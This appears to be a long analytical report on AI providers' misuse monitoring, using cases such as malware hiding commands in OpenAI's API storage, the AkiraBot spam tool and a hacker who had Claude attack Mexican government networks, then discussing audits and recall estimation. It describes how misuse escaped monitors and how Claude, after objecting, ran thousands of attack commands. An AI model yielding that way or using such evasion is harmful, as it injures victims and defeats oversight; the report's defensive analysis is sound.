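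The intruders used only the interface's message storage, where they left encrypted commands. SesameOp collected the commands, decrypted them, ran them on the infected computer and posted encrypted results for the intruders to pick up.

No model processed or generated any of these messages. Microsoft says the account made only limited calls to the interface and did not otherwise use OpenAI's models or services. There were therefore no prompts, responses or activations of the kind that monitors use, so even a perfect classifier would have had no input. An alarm based on high volume would probably have missed the account too.

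The usage pattern might have revealed the misuse sooner. This is an inference from Microsoft's description, and nobody has published a test of it. The account stored messages in a service built for AI agents but never had an agent answer them. Developers who abandon a project may do the same, so this alone would be weak evidence. The messages were also encrypted, which strengthens the evidence because a model can do nothing useful with text it can't decrypt, so an honest developer has little reason to store it there.

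The victim had better evidence than the AI provider. Microsoft gave other organisations a search that lists which programs on their computers connect to OpenAI's API and how often. A programming tool on that list would deserve a closer look if nobody had set it up to use AI, whereas a chatbot application would be unremarkable.

Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled an API key and the account behind it. Microsoft published its report on 3 November 2025 but did not say when OpenAI disabled them or when the malware first contacted OpenAI. That first contact could have been well after the intruders got in.

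### Marketing messages to 420,000 websites

Unlike the SesameOp operators, the people behind a spam tool called AkiraBot used a model's answers, but each answer looked like ordinary advertising. The tool posted offers of dubious help with search-engine rankings through the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites. According to *AkiraBot*, a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, the tool copied text from a business's website and sent it to an OpenAI model with a request for a personalised sales message. The model's standing instruction was "You are a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages."

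An honest advertising agency could use the same instruction. The messages were spam because the recipients had not asked for them and the tool got past the websites' checks for automated visitors, but neither fact was visible in the exchange.

SentinelLABS found files dating back to September 2024. The tool's logs listed more than 420,000 website addresses as targets, and the logs from January 2025 recorded over 80,000 successful deliveries. The Hacker News (2025) reported the findings in April 2025, so the known activity lasted about seven months. If the tool requested one message per address, it averaged about 2,000 requests to OpenAI a day. That would be a lot for a person but not for a company's marketing software, so volume would not have distinguished this customer from many legitimate ones.

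The prompts may have been more useful for detection than the responses. Every message was different, which made the messages harder for spam filters to catch, but the instruction that produced them stayed much the same. Each version of the tool also used one of two API keys, which SentinelLABS used to link versions with different names. OpenAI could presumably have grouped the requests in the same way and asked the customer how it was sending hundreds of thousands of sales messages. This is also an inference, and honest agencies would have received the same question.

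Some recipients had already left one-star reviews on the consumer site Trustpilot, calling the ranking service a scam or saying it had spammed them. But like the accounts department that received the bank letter, they had no reason to contact OpenAI.

OpenAI told SentinelLABS that it had disabled "the API key involved" and would disable any associated assets. OpenAI mentioned only one key, although SentinelLABS had found two. The Hacker News reported that OpenAI had also disabled other assets. SentinelLABS expected the campaign to keep evolving.

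### The intrusion into Mexican government systems

In the next case, the text contained much clearer signs of misuse. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, was testing new ways to observe hackers online when it found a large set of conversations with Claude that someone had left publicly accessible. According to Claims Journal (2026), the conversations showed a user directing Claude to find weaknesses in Mexican government networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft of data.

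Early on, Claude warned the user about signs of malicious intent. It called instructions to delete logs and hide the command history "red flags" because an authorised tester would need to document the work. The user eventually got past these objections, and Claude ran thousands of commands on government networks, though it still refused some requests during the attack.

Both AI companies confirmed part of this account. Anthropic said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. OpenAI said the same person had tried to use its models in ways that broke its rules, and that it had banned those accounts too. Gambit and OpenAI disagree about how much ChatGPT helped. Gambit says the hacker asked ChatGPT for advice on moving through the networks and on the chance of detection, while OpenAI says its tools refused.

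The extent of the theft is less certain than the use of Claude. Gambit reported 150 gigabytes of stolen data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. That is more than Mexico's population, so it can't be a count of living people. The national electoral institute, which Gambit listed among the victims, said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco denied being breached. Gambit also had a commercial reason to attract attention, because it announced $61 million of funding along with the research. These are reasons to treat the totals as Gambit's estimates, but not to doubt Anthropic's confirmation that the attack happened.

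Accounts differ even on how long the campaign lasted. Claims Journal reported on 25 February that it started in December 2025 and lasted about a month. Live Science, which also cites the technical report Gambit published on 10 April, says it ran from December to mid-February and counts nine government agencies.

Anthropic's public statement leaves unclear whether a classifier had flagged the accounts before Gambit's findings, so this cannot confidently be called silent misuse. There were signs to flag, since Claude's responses contained objections and its actions through tools targeted real government systems. A monitor that recorded each refusal and checked whether the same account later got the same help could probably have flagged the misuse within the first conversations, though this is an inference. Such a monitor could also flag professional security testers, who meet refusals, explain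 themselves and continue with authorised work. To tell them from this user, the provider would have needed proof that the network's owner had agreed to the test.

Monitoring the model's internal signals might also have helped. An Anthropic representative said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the company's newest models, included probes that could disrupt misuse. In this case the probes would only have needed to react faster or more reliably than the text checks, not to find anything hidden.

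The bans may not have stopped the people responsible. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, appears to link Gambit's findings to a group of attacks it tracks under a single label. The digital certificates for the servers in those attacks date from 27 February, 20 April and 19 June 2026. The earliest is from three days after Gambit's first post. If the link is right, the attackers were still setting up servers almost four months after the disclosure. They could have done this without Claude or ChatGPT, so the certificates are not evidence that they regained access to either.

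### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. An automatic system had flagged her use of the account and people had reviewed it, so this was not silent misuse.

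Conversations describing scenarios that involved gun violence triggered the flag, according to Mother Jones (2026). According to one of the lawsuits against OpenAI, reported in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the system labelled the account for "gun violence activity and planning". A group of employees debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a credible and imminent risk of physical harm, so OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police.

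Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and continued to talk to ChatGPT. OpenAI's existing system for recognising banned users who return missed the account. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter of 26 February that the company discovered it only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI then gave the information to the police. In MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a police spokesman confirmed that OpenAI got in touch after the shooting.

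Reading the text was enough to find the user of the first account, but the account signals failed to catch the second. Since OpenAI found the second account once it had a name to look for, its records presumably contained something that could be connected with that name. They may also have contained enough to connect the two accounts before OpenAI had the name, but O'Leary's letter neither confirms this nor rules it out.

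Under the rules of the time, an earlier match would have led to another ban, but Van Rootselaar could have tried again. It would also have shown reviewers that someone banned over violent content had come back. They might have judged that more serious than the original conversations, but there is no way to know whether they would have called the police or whether a call would have prevented the attack.

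OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would report the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting returning users and regularly review the thresholds at which automatic systems flag violent content. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to DW.

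Much of the conversations may soon become public. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered their release in December 2026, in lawsuits brought by victims, their families and the government of British Columbia. The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that a federal communications privacy law covered the accounts, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The release could help outsiders judge whether a classifier should have flagged anything in the second account. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT engaged with Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies, which is a separate question from whether OpenAI should have noticed them.

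### From first use to discovery

The dates of these cases are incomplete, especially the start dates. An outsider can usually establish when a campaign was discovered but has to infer when it began from old files or the victim's memory.

| Case | First known use of the AI service | First known flag | Discovery | Provider's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Unknown; the intruders arrived several months before July 2025 | None known | July 2025, by Microsoft | Key and account disabled by 3 November 2025 |
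| AkiraBot | September 2024, judging by file dates | None known | By April 2025, by SentinelLABS | Key disabled by April 2025 |
| Mexican intrusion | December 2025 | None known, though Claude objected in its responses | By 24 February 2026, by Gambit | Accounts banned by 25 February 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge, first account | Unknown | June 2025 | June 2025, by OpenAI | Ban in June 2025; no report to police |
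| Tumbler Ridge, second account | After the June 2025 ban | None known | After 10 February 2026, by OpenAI, once the name was public | Details passed to police by 26 February 2026 |

The delay was at most about seven months for AkiraBot, under three months for the Mexican intrusion and at most eight months for the second Tumbler Ridge account. The actual delays may have been shorter, because whoever found the misuse may have noticed it some time before publishing, and the second account may have been opened long after the ban.

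Delays of this length can limit what a provider is able to investigate. If OpenAI kept AkiraBot's unflagged requests only for its default maximum of 30 days, by April 2025 it would have had the text of roughly the last seventh of the campaign. SentinelLABS could look back further than OpenAI by using the tool's own logs.

The average of the three delays is not a reliable estimate of the typical delay, because cases that take longer to discover are less likely to have been discovered yet. Suppose ten campaigns start every month, and five are discovered after three months and the other five after two years. An observer who counts discoveries at the end of the first year will find 45 campaigns, all from the quick group, with an average delay of three months. The true average is 13.5 months. Even a much longer study would leave out campaigns that nobody ever discovers.

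### Why each case escaped notice

The cases differ in which of the four ways of escaping notice applied. The entries below rest partly on inference, because neither AI company has published its internal records.

| Case | Harm not in the text | Harm visible only across many texts | Little or no inspection | Flag without effective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SesameOp | Yes; the messages were encrypted and the harm was on the victim's computer | Possibly, in the repeated storage of unreadable messages | Probably, since no model processed them | No flag known |
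| AkiraBot | Yes; the messages read like normal advertising | Partly; repetition showed the scale but not the lack of consent | Unknown | No flag known |
| Mexican intrusion | No; Claude itself objected | Partly, as the attack took thousands of commands | Unknown | Possibly; refusals did not end the campaign |
| Tumbler Ridge | No for the first account; unknown for the second | Possibly; the two accounts together were more worrying than either alone | Unknown for the second account | Yes; the ban did not keep the user out and nobody told the police |

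The Mexican intrusion fits the table worst because an ordinary classifier error is among its most likely explanations. No improvement in reading the text would have exposed SesameOp. AkiraBot falls between the two, since a provider could have discovered the scale of the activity from its own records but would have needed outside information to establish that the messages were spam.

### Hindsight

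The suggestions above about what might have revealed the misuse sooner were all made with knowledge of the outcome, so they may reflect *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once one knows that it happened. After an attack, investigators search the attacker's history for warning signs and usually find some. They rarely search the histories of people who did nothing, where the same signs may be common.

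Suppose a provider bans 2,000 accounts a year for describing gun violence, and two of those users later attack someone. Only one in 1,000 banned users became an attacker, though in hindsight the bans seem like unmistakable warnings because both attackers had received one. If the provider had reported all 2,000 users to the police, 1,998 of the reports would have been about people who were not going to attack anyone. Many of them might have been writing fiction, or have been in distress and in need of a different kind of help.

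Anyone who applies OpenAI's new criteria to the June 2025 account knows what its owner did, which affects how much weight to give the company's statement that it would now report the account. In a fairer test, reviewers who don't know the outcomes would read Van Rootselaar's records mixed with those of other users whom OpenAI banned for similar content at the time, and decide which ones to report. The new criteria would be a real improvement if the reviewers picked out Van Rootselaar's account and few others, but would mainly produce more reports if they picked nearly all of them.

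But not every warning sign was visible only in hindsight. The account alarmed OpenAI's employees in June 2025, before any outcome could bias them, and Claude objected to the instructions of the hacker in the Mexican case during the attack. It is still unclear why recognising the danger did not lead to more action in these two cases. The proposed warning signs for SesameOp and AkiraBot, by contrast, come entirely from reports written afterwards, and only OpenAI could find out how many innocent customers also show them.

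### Why the cases give no rate

Three campaigns that outsiders discovered can't show how many there were. The number discovered is the total multiplied by the chance of discovery:

total = number discovered ÷ chance of discovery

Three discoveries suggest a total of about ten such campaigns if outsiders discover 30% of them, and 3,000 if they discover 0.1%. The reports from Microsoft, SentinelLABS and Gambit don't indicate which rate is closer to the truth.

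The chance of discovery also varies from one offender to another, often for reasons unrelated to the harm they cause. Gambit found the Mexican campaign because someone had left the conversations exposed. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays a more recent WIRED story about four groups that the security company CrowdStrike observed between May and August 2026. All four had left the servers behind their attacks openly accessible. Bot Mutiny had not reviewed CrowdStrike's own report, so the details are second-hand. Even if they are right, researchers can learn very little from these cases about hackers who secure their servers.

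Provider reports do not give the missing total. Anthropic's September report has no broader figures for how much misuse the company detects (Martin 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

The cases are also a poor basis for comparing companies. OpenAI appears in all four and Anthropic in one, but this is not evidence that OpenAI's monitoring is worse. A service with more users will miss more offenders even if it catches the same share of them. Security firms also choose what to investigate, and a company that cooperates with them and confirms their findings will have more confirmed cases than one that stays silent.

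## What surveys and sampling say about uncounted misuse

Measuring unnoticed misuse requires examining users and conversations that nobody has flagged or reported. AI companies have published very little work of this kind. Social networks have been trying to measure undetected abuse for longer, but their detection figures can easily be mistaken for recall, the share of all abuse that is caught.

### What user reports detect

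For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed online services about how they detect abuse. She sent a questionnaire to 58 people connected with more than 50 organisations and analysed answers from 13 people at 11 organisations. Their services ranged from a discussion site with about 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp, with about 2 billion.

Pfefferkorn calls a technique *content-dependent* if the provider must be able to read users' messages and files whenever it wants, as automated scanning requires. Other techniques are *content-oblivious*, such as analysing metadata (internet addresses, for example, or how often an account sends messages). User reports are also content-oblivious, because someone else brings the content to the provider.

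All 13 respondents said their service used reports. Nine said it used metadata, and nine said it scanned content automatically. Pfefferkorn asked which of the three was most useful for detecting each of 12 kinds of abuse. The table leaves out respondents who didn't know or didn't choose.

| Kind of abuse | Scanning content | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse imagery | 7 | 0 | 2 |
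| Grooming and other child sexual exploitation | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Phishing or malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots or inauthentic behaviour | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Harassment and threats | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| False information | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Terrorism or violent extremism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Pornography | 2 | 1 | 4 |

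User reports came first or tied for first in every category except child sexual abuse imagery. Some respondents had no scanning to compare with user reports, but the pattern mostly held among the nine who did. In that group, reports still led scanning five to one for both harassment and hate speech. Scanning moved ahead for phishing and grooming, and metadata came first for bots.

The sample is small, mostly American, and drawn largely from organisations where Pfefferkorn or her supervisor had contacts. The questionnaire also didn't define "most useful". Respondents could judge a technique by the cases it had found, but they couldn't count the abuse that every technique had missed.

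In this survey, reports work best where the abuse has an unwilling recipient. Someone who receives a threat knows about it and has a reason to complain, but Pfefferkorn notes that some recipients of child abuse imagery want it and have no interest in reporting it. Reports also have limits on Pinterest, an image-sharing network. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), who work there, found that the amount of rule-breaking content people saw correlated only weakly with the number of confirmed reports.

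A private AI chat usually resembles the second situation, because often the only witness is the person who wanted the harmful answer. Self-harm is a partial exception, since the user is also the person in danger, but no worried friend is there to report the chat. Even victims who talk to the model may not be able to reach its provider. At least 25,000 people exchanged messages with the AI personas on the Chinese studio's dating apps, and any complaint they made inside an app would presumably have gone to the studio that was deceiving them.

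Reports also contain many errors. Kantor (2020), in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, says Facebook users may report things they dislike, such as content from rival sports teams or spoilers for television shows. When Twitter let people in three countries report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports were actionable, according to Pfefferkorn. An AI provider that made reporting easier would probably learn of more misuse, but the number of reports would still be a poor measure of how much misuse occurred.

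### Actors, behaviour and content

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) divides online disinformation into the people behind a campaign, the techniques they use to make it look bigger than it is, and what they post. Content is the most visible of the three because anyone can read it. Finding out who wrote a post, or whether a hundred accounts belong to one person, usually takes information that only the platform has.

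One of François's examples shows how far apart in time the three can be identified. In September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread false news of a chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the story as a hoax. Investigators later established that the accounts were coordinated, and technology platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm", had run them. Reading the posts was enough to identify the hoax quickly in this case because anyone in the area could check that the story was false.

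In March 2019, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines because the people behind them had coordinated with one another and used fake accounts. It said it was acting on this behavior, not on what they had posted. Facebook did not need to judge the posts, which later analysis found included hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians.

In AI misuse, content corresponds to prompts and responses, behaviour to usage patterns, and actors to account signals. These categories fit imperfectly because deceptive behaviour on a social network happens on the platform itself, whereas an AI provider may record only the writing of articles that are then spread through fake websites and accounts on other companies' services. The provider can therefore lack evidence about behaviour as well as actors, even if it keeps everything its service processed.

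A reviewer who labels conversations by reading them is measuring harmful content. That reviewer would label the letter about the supplier's new bank account harmless, however large the survey was.

### Recall when reviewers read only flags

In medicine, *verification bias* arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. Patients with a false negative on the first test seldom get the definitive test, so the first test appears to miss fewer cases than it does.

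Misuse monitoring has the same problem when reviewers read only flagged conversations. In the earlier example, a monitor caught 600 of 1,000 harmful conversations. The reviewers would find the same 600 whether the monitor had missed 40 others or 40,000. If they also followed up complaints and found 30 more, they would calculate a recall of 95% (600 of 630), although the true figure is 60%.

The *Verification bias* entry in Catalog of Bias, an online guide to errors in health research, suggests giving the definitive test to a random sample of participants. It advises caution with statistical corrections made afterwards. The equivalent for an AI provider is to have reviewers read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

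### Three figures for hate speech on Facebook

Meta publishes a *proactive rate* for hate speech on Facebook, which is the percentage of the hate speech it removed that it found before users reported it. The rate rose from 23.6% at the end of 2017 to about 95% in late 2020, and *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) put it at over 97%. The rate leaves out hate speech that was never removed, so it doesn't show that Facebook caught 97% of all hate speech.

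Internal Facebook documents leaked in 2021 included low estimates of how much hate speech the company's automated systems caught. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that in mid-2019 a senior engineer estimated that the systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech on the platform. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3% to 5%.

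Both sets of figures can be right, because they have different denominators:

| Measure | What it counts | As a share of | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | Hate speech that Facebook found and acted on before a user reported it | All hate speech that Facebook acted on | Over 97% (2021) |
| Leaked estimate | Views of the hate speech posts that automated systems removed | All views of hate speech that broke the rules | 3–5% (March 2021) |
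| Prevalence | Views of hate speech | Views of all content | About 0.05% (2021) |

Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook acts on 40 of them, 39 before anyone complains. Its proactive rate is 97.5%, but it has acted on only 4% of the hateful messages. If the other 960 get 1,000 views each, out of 1.92 billion views on the whole service, prevalence is 0.05%, ignoring any views of the 40.

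Of the three, only the leaked estimate resembles recall, and it is uncertain because reports of it differ. CBS News' *Whistleblower*, an interview with the former employee Frances Haugen, quotes a 2021 internal study estimating that Facebook may act on "as little as 3-5% of hate", without mentioning views. A share of posts can differ greatly from a share of views if a few posts go viral.

Rosen, then the company's vice president of integrity, replied that removals were the wrong thing to focus on. When Facebook's systems suspected hate speech but weren't confident enough to delete it, they could show the post to fewer people. This is a fair objection to using the leaked figures to measure everything Facebook did. But Rosen acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

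The proactive rate can even rise when detection gets worse. Suppose a company finds 95 posts itself and removes 5 more after complaints, for a rate of 95%. If it makes complaining harder and receives only two valid complaints, the rate rises to 97.9%, although the company removes three fewer posts. According to Fox Business, the leaked documents say Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which inflated the apparent success of its automated systems. Meta's *Proactive rate* gives another example. If spammers posted the same malicious link 10 million times and the company caught it before anyone complained, the rate would rise with no improvement in the technology.

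### Measuring prevalence

Prevalence comes closer to measuring uncounted misuse because it doesn't depend on anyone having already detected the content. Facebook samples the content people see, and reviewers in different languages and regions label what breaks the rules. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Kantor reports that hate speech made up 0.10% to 0.11% of views between July and September 2020. A year later, Rosen gave a figure about half as high.

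Few companies publish such figures. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) identified only three platforms that did, Facebook, YouTube and Snap, and described Facebook's exact method as unclear. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives prevalence for several kinds of content. It also measures wrongful enforcement by precision, which was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Its overview gives no figure for recall.

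Prevalence alone is not enough to calculate recall. It measures what is left after enforcement, so a low figure could mean that Meta catches most hate speech or that people post little of it. The units also differ, since Meta counts removals in posts and prevalence in views.

After January 2025, Meta largely stopped removing hate speech automatically. *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, by the Australian campaign group the Online Hate Prevention Institute, points out that in Meta's figures, removals on Facebook fell by 79% while the prevalence of hate speech barely moved. The institute argues that this "should not be possible" unless users would never have seen the removed posts or the prevalence measure misses what they do see.

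The leaked estimates suggest another explanation. If removed posts still accounted for only about 4% of hate speech views, leaving up 79% of them would raise prevalence by only about 3%, from 0.05% to 0.052%, which rounding would hide. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Posts that no longer break the rules are no longer counted, even though people still see them. An AI provider could lower its own measured prevalence in the same way by changing its usage policy.

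The institute also objects to the denominator. It calculates that Australian Facebook users view hateful material about 577,000 times a year per 100,000 users. That averages nearly six views per person, which sounds far worse than a few hundredths of one percent.

An AI chat provider would have to count harmful conversations, accounts or projects rather than views, because usually only one person sees each response and a single answer could help that person do enormous harm. The provider's recall, meaning the share of misuse it detects, would differ depending on which of these it counted.

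### Auditing unflagged conversations

A random audit could in principle supply the missing number, but serious misuse is much rarer than hate speech. In the earlier example, 400 harmful conversations remained among 99.9 million unflagged ones. An audit of 100,000 would be expected to find:

100,000 × 400 ÷ 99,900,000 ≈ 0.4

The most likely result, with a probability of about 67%, is that reviewers read 100,000 conversations and find nothing. To work out what an empty audit rules out, let *p* be the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful. The largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none satisfies:

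(1 − *p*)^100,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 100,000

The provider can say with 95% confidence only that it missed misuse in no more than 0.003% of the 99.9 million conversations, or about 3,000. Since it caught 600, its recall could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

Larger audits give more precise estimates. If the 100 million conversations are one month's traffic, a year of monthly audits covers 1.2 million conversations and should find about five missed cases. Finding exactly five would put the number missed each month between about 135 and 970, and recall between 38% and 82%. To estimate the monthly number to within about 20%, reviewers would need to find around 100 missed cases, which means auditing 25 million conversations.

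People couldn't read that many, but a language model could. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day at about 95% less than the cost of human review, according to Dobi and colleagues. At that speed, 25 million conversations would take less than a month. The remaining difficulty is the model's mistakes. A well-known correction recovers the true share of violations from the share the model reports:

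true share = (reported share − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the model's recall and *f* is its false positive rate. Suppose *r* is 90% and *f* is 0.1%. Nearly everything the model flags is then a false alarm, and the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If the provider believed *f* was 0.099% instead of 0.1%, it would estimate about 1,500 missed cases instead of 400. People would therefore have to check the flagged conversations, which in an audit of 25 million would be about 25,000 harmless ones and 90 harmful ones. That is possible, but it means reading the private conversations of thousands of people whom nobody suspected.

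An audit can also sample only what the provider has kept, which excludes conversations under zero data retention and any text already deleted. A sample of single conversations misses harm spread over many. A provider could instead sample accounts and give reviewers a month of each one's activity. Reviewers might then notice that one user had written fifty bank letters for fifty different suppliers, but they could examine far fewer accounts than conversations.

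### Sampling riskier conversations more heavily

An audit finds more misuse if it samples more heavily from conversations that are likely to be harmful. The results remain valid as long as the provider knows each conversation's chance of selection and weights the sampled ones by the inverse of that chance. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest, favouring items with many views and high risk scores from the company's safety models but leaving every item some chance of selection. In three policy areas, adding the risk scores to the sampling increased the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4.

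Suppose an AI provider divides its unflagged conversations into the 1 million with the highest risk scores and the remaining 98.9 million. The first group contains 300 of the 400 missed cases, and reviewers read 50,000 conversations from each group.

| Group | Conversations | Missed cases | Number audited | Expected finds | Conversations each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 1 million | 300 | 50,000 | 15 | 20 |
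| Lower risk | 98.9 million | 100 | 50,000 | 0.05 | About 1,980 |

The same effort now finds about 15 cases instead of 0.4. This implies about 300 missed cases in the higher-risk group, with a 95% range of roughly 170 to 500. The provider's monitor therefore misses at least 170 cases, so its recall can't be much above 78%.

However, it has learned less about the other group. Reviewers read only half as many of those conversations as in the simple audit, so finding no misuse there is compatible with up to about 5,900 missed cases, nearly twice the simple audit's limit. A single case found there would add almost 2,000 to the estimate. Dobi and colleagues describe the same weakness, in which a few heavily weighted items can change the whole day's figure.

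If the risk score comes from the same classifier that sets the flags, the audit will mostly find cases that fell just short of the threshold. The bank letter will be in the lower-risk group with millions of honest letters. Scores based on account signals, usage patterns or a probe would make the audit more likely to find what the text classifier misses, though reviewers would still need enough evidence to recognise the harm.

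Pinterest's success is also only a loose guide to what an AI provider could achieve. The company keeps its violation rates confidential, but the paper's simulation assumes that 0.5% of items break the rules. At that rate, 100,000 random items would contain about 500 violations.

### Estimating a total from two channels

Ecologists use another method, *capture–recapture*, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count how many have marks. A provider could treat two ways of finding misuse as the two catches.

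Suppose a classifier finds 60 harmful projects and outside reports reveal 40, with 12 projects on both lists. The classifier found 12 of the 40 that outsiders reported, or 30%. If outsiders are equally likely to report any project, whether or not the classifier found it, then the classifier presumably found 30% of all projects:

total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two channels together found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 projects, which leaves 112 of the estimated 200 unseen. The method doesn't require auditing innocent users' conversations, but the estimate is imprecise with so few cases. If the true total were 200, chance could easily produce an overlap from 7 to 17, which would give estimates from 343 down to 141.

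A larger problem is that the channels are unlikely to be independent, because both classifiers and outsiders are more likely to notice careless offenders. Suppose there are 1,000 projects, of which 80 are conspicuous and 920 discreet. The classifier finds 40 conspicuous and 20 discreet projects, and outsiders find 24 conspicuous and 16 discreet. About 12 of the conspicuous projects will be on both lists, and probably none of the discreet ones. The totals are again 60, 40 and 12, so the estimate is again 200, but 912 projects are unseen instead of 112.

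Estimating the two groups separately would help only with the conspicuous projects, for which 40 × 24 ÷ 12 gives the correct total of 80. The overlap for the discreet projects is zero, so the formula would require dividing by zero.

Dependence can also push the estimate up. If the classifier leads to a quick ban, the project may end before it harms anyone who could report it. In the case with 200 projects, if early bans prevent 8 of the 12 shared projects from producing a report, outsiders find 32 projects, 4 of them shared, and the estimate rises to 480. Anthropic's two checks on uploaded images are an extreme case. One matches known child abuse images and the other looks for new ones, so they have almost no overlap by design, and the formula would produce a total that is far too large.

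Capture–recapture also leaves out any project that neither channel could find. If nobody connects a fraudulent letter with a model, and no classifier would flag it, the letter appears on neither list and is missing from any estimate based on them.

Misuse cases that outsiders noticed first could start a second list, but the provider would have to disclose whether it had already flagged each account when the outsider got in touch. Neither company has clearly disclosed this for SesameOp, AkiraBot or the Mexican intrusion, and three cases would be far too few anyway.

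### What AI providers have published

The figures that AI providers released in 2025 and 2026 mostly count what they found or blocked. Anthropic has published more totals than most, so its totals are useful to compare with what an estimate of recall requires.

| Published figure | What it counts | What is missing for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4 million accounts banned, January to June 2026 | Enforcement of all kinds, including bans for location | How many bans were for harmful use, and how many harmful accounts stayed open |
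| 15,079 child-safety reports in the same period | Mostly uploaded images that Anthropic detected | Abuse images that passed its checks |
| 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, March 2025 to March 2026 | Banned users whose activity Anthropic could describe | Cyber misuse by users it did not ban |
| 0.05% of requests that a new classifier would have refused, December 2025 | Flags, right or wrong | Harmful requests among the other 99.95% |
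| About 35 research efforts in a 30-day sweep, reported in September 2026 | Work linked to institutions of adversarial states | How many were harmful, how many had already caused a flag, and how many had no visible link |

The eightfold rise in bans from one half-year to the next shows the problem with the first row. Misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or Anthropic may have enforced its location rules more strictly, and any of these would produce the same total.

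The 30-day sweep is the closest of these to a survey because Anthropic started with a group of users rather than a set of flags. Investigators could therefore find work that the biological safety classifier had let through, and they learned something about how common harmless research was in the group.

The sweep would give a rough recall for that group if Anthropic published how many of the 35 efforts were concerning and how many of those the classifier had flagged. For example, if investigators judged that 10 should have been stopped or reviewed, and the classifier had flagged 4 of them, its recall would be 40%, though with only 10 cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Anthropic has published neither number, and it may not be able to determine the first, because it does not know whether the scientists in its published biology cases intended harm.

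Even then, the figure would cover only people whom Anthropic could connect with the institutions. It would leave out a scientist who used a reseller and never mentioned an employer, or one whose requests went through a service with zero data retention. These may be the users most worth finding, so recall within the sweep could be much higher than recall among all researchers at the same institutions.

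A usable estimate would start with one kind of harm and a fixed definition of a case. The provider would publish how many cases it caught, how it sampled the unflagged traffic, and how many missed cases the sample contained. Reviewers would label the conversations without knowing which had been flagged, so that flags could not influence them. Outsiders could check the work, much as Meta promised in 2021 to have the accounting firm EY audit its measurements.

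Providers have little commercial reason to do this. A company that ran the simple audit of 100,000 conversations and found nothing could honestly claim only that its recall was at least 17%. If a competitor published a ban total in the millions or a proactive rate of 97%, most readers would think the competitor's monitoring was better.
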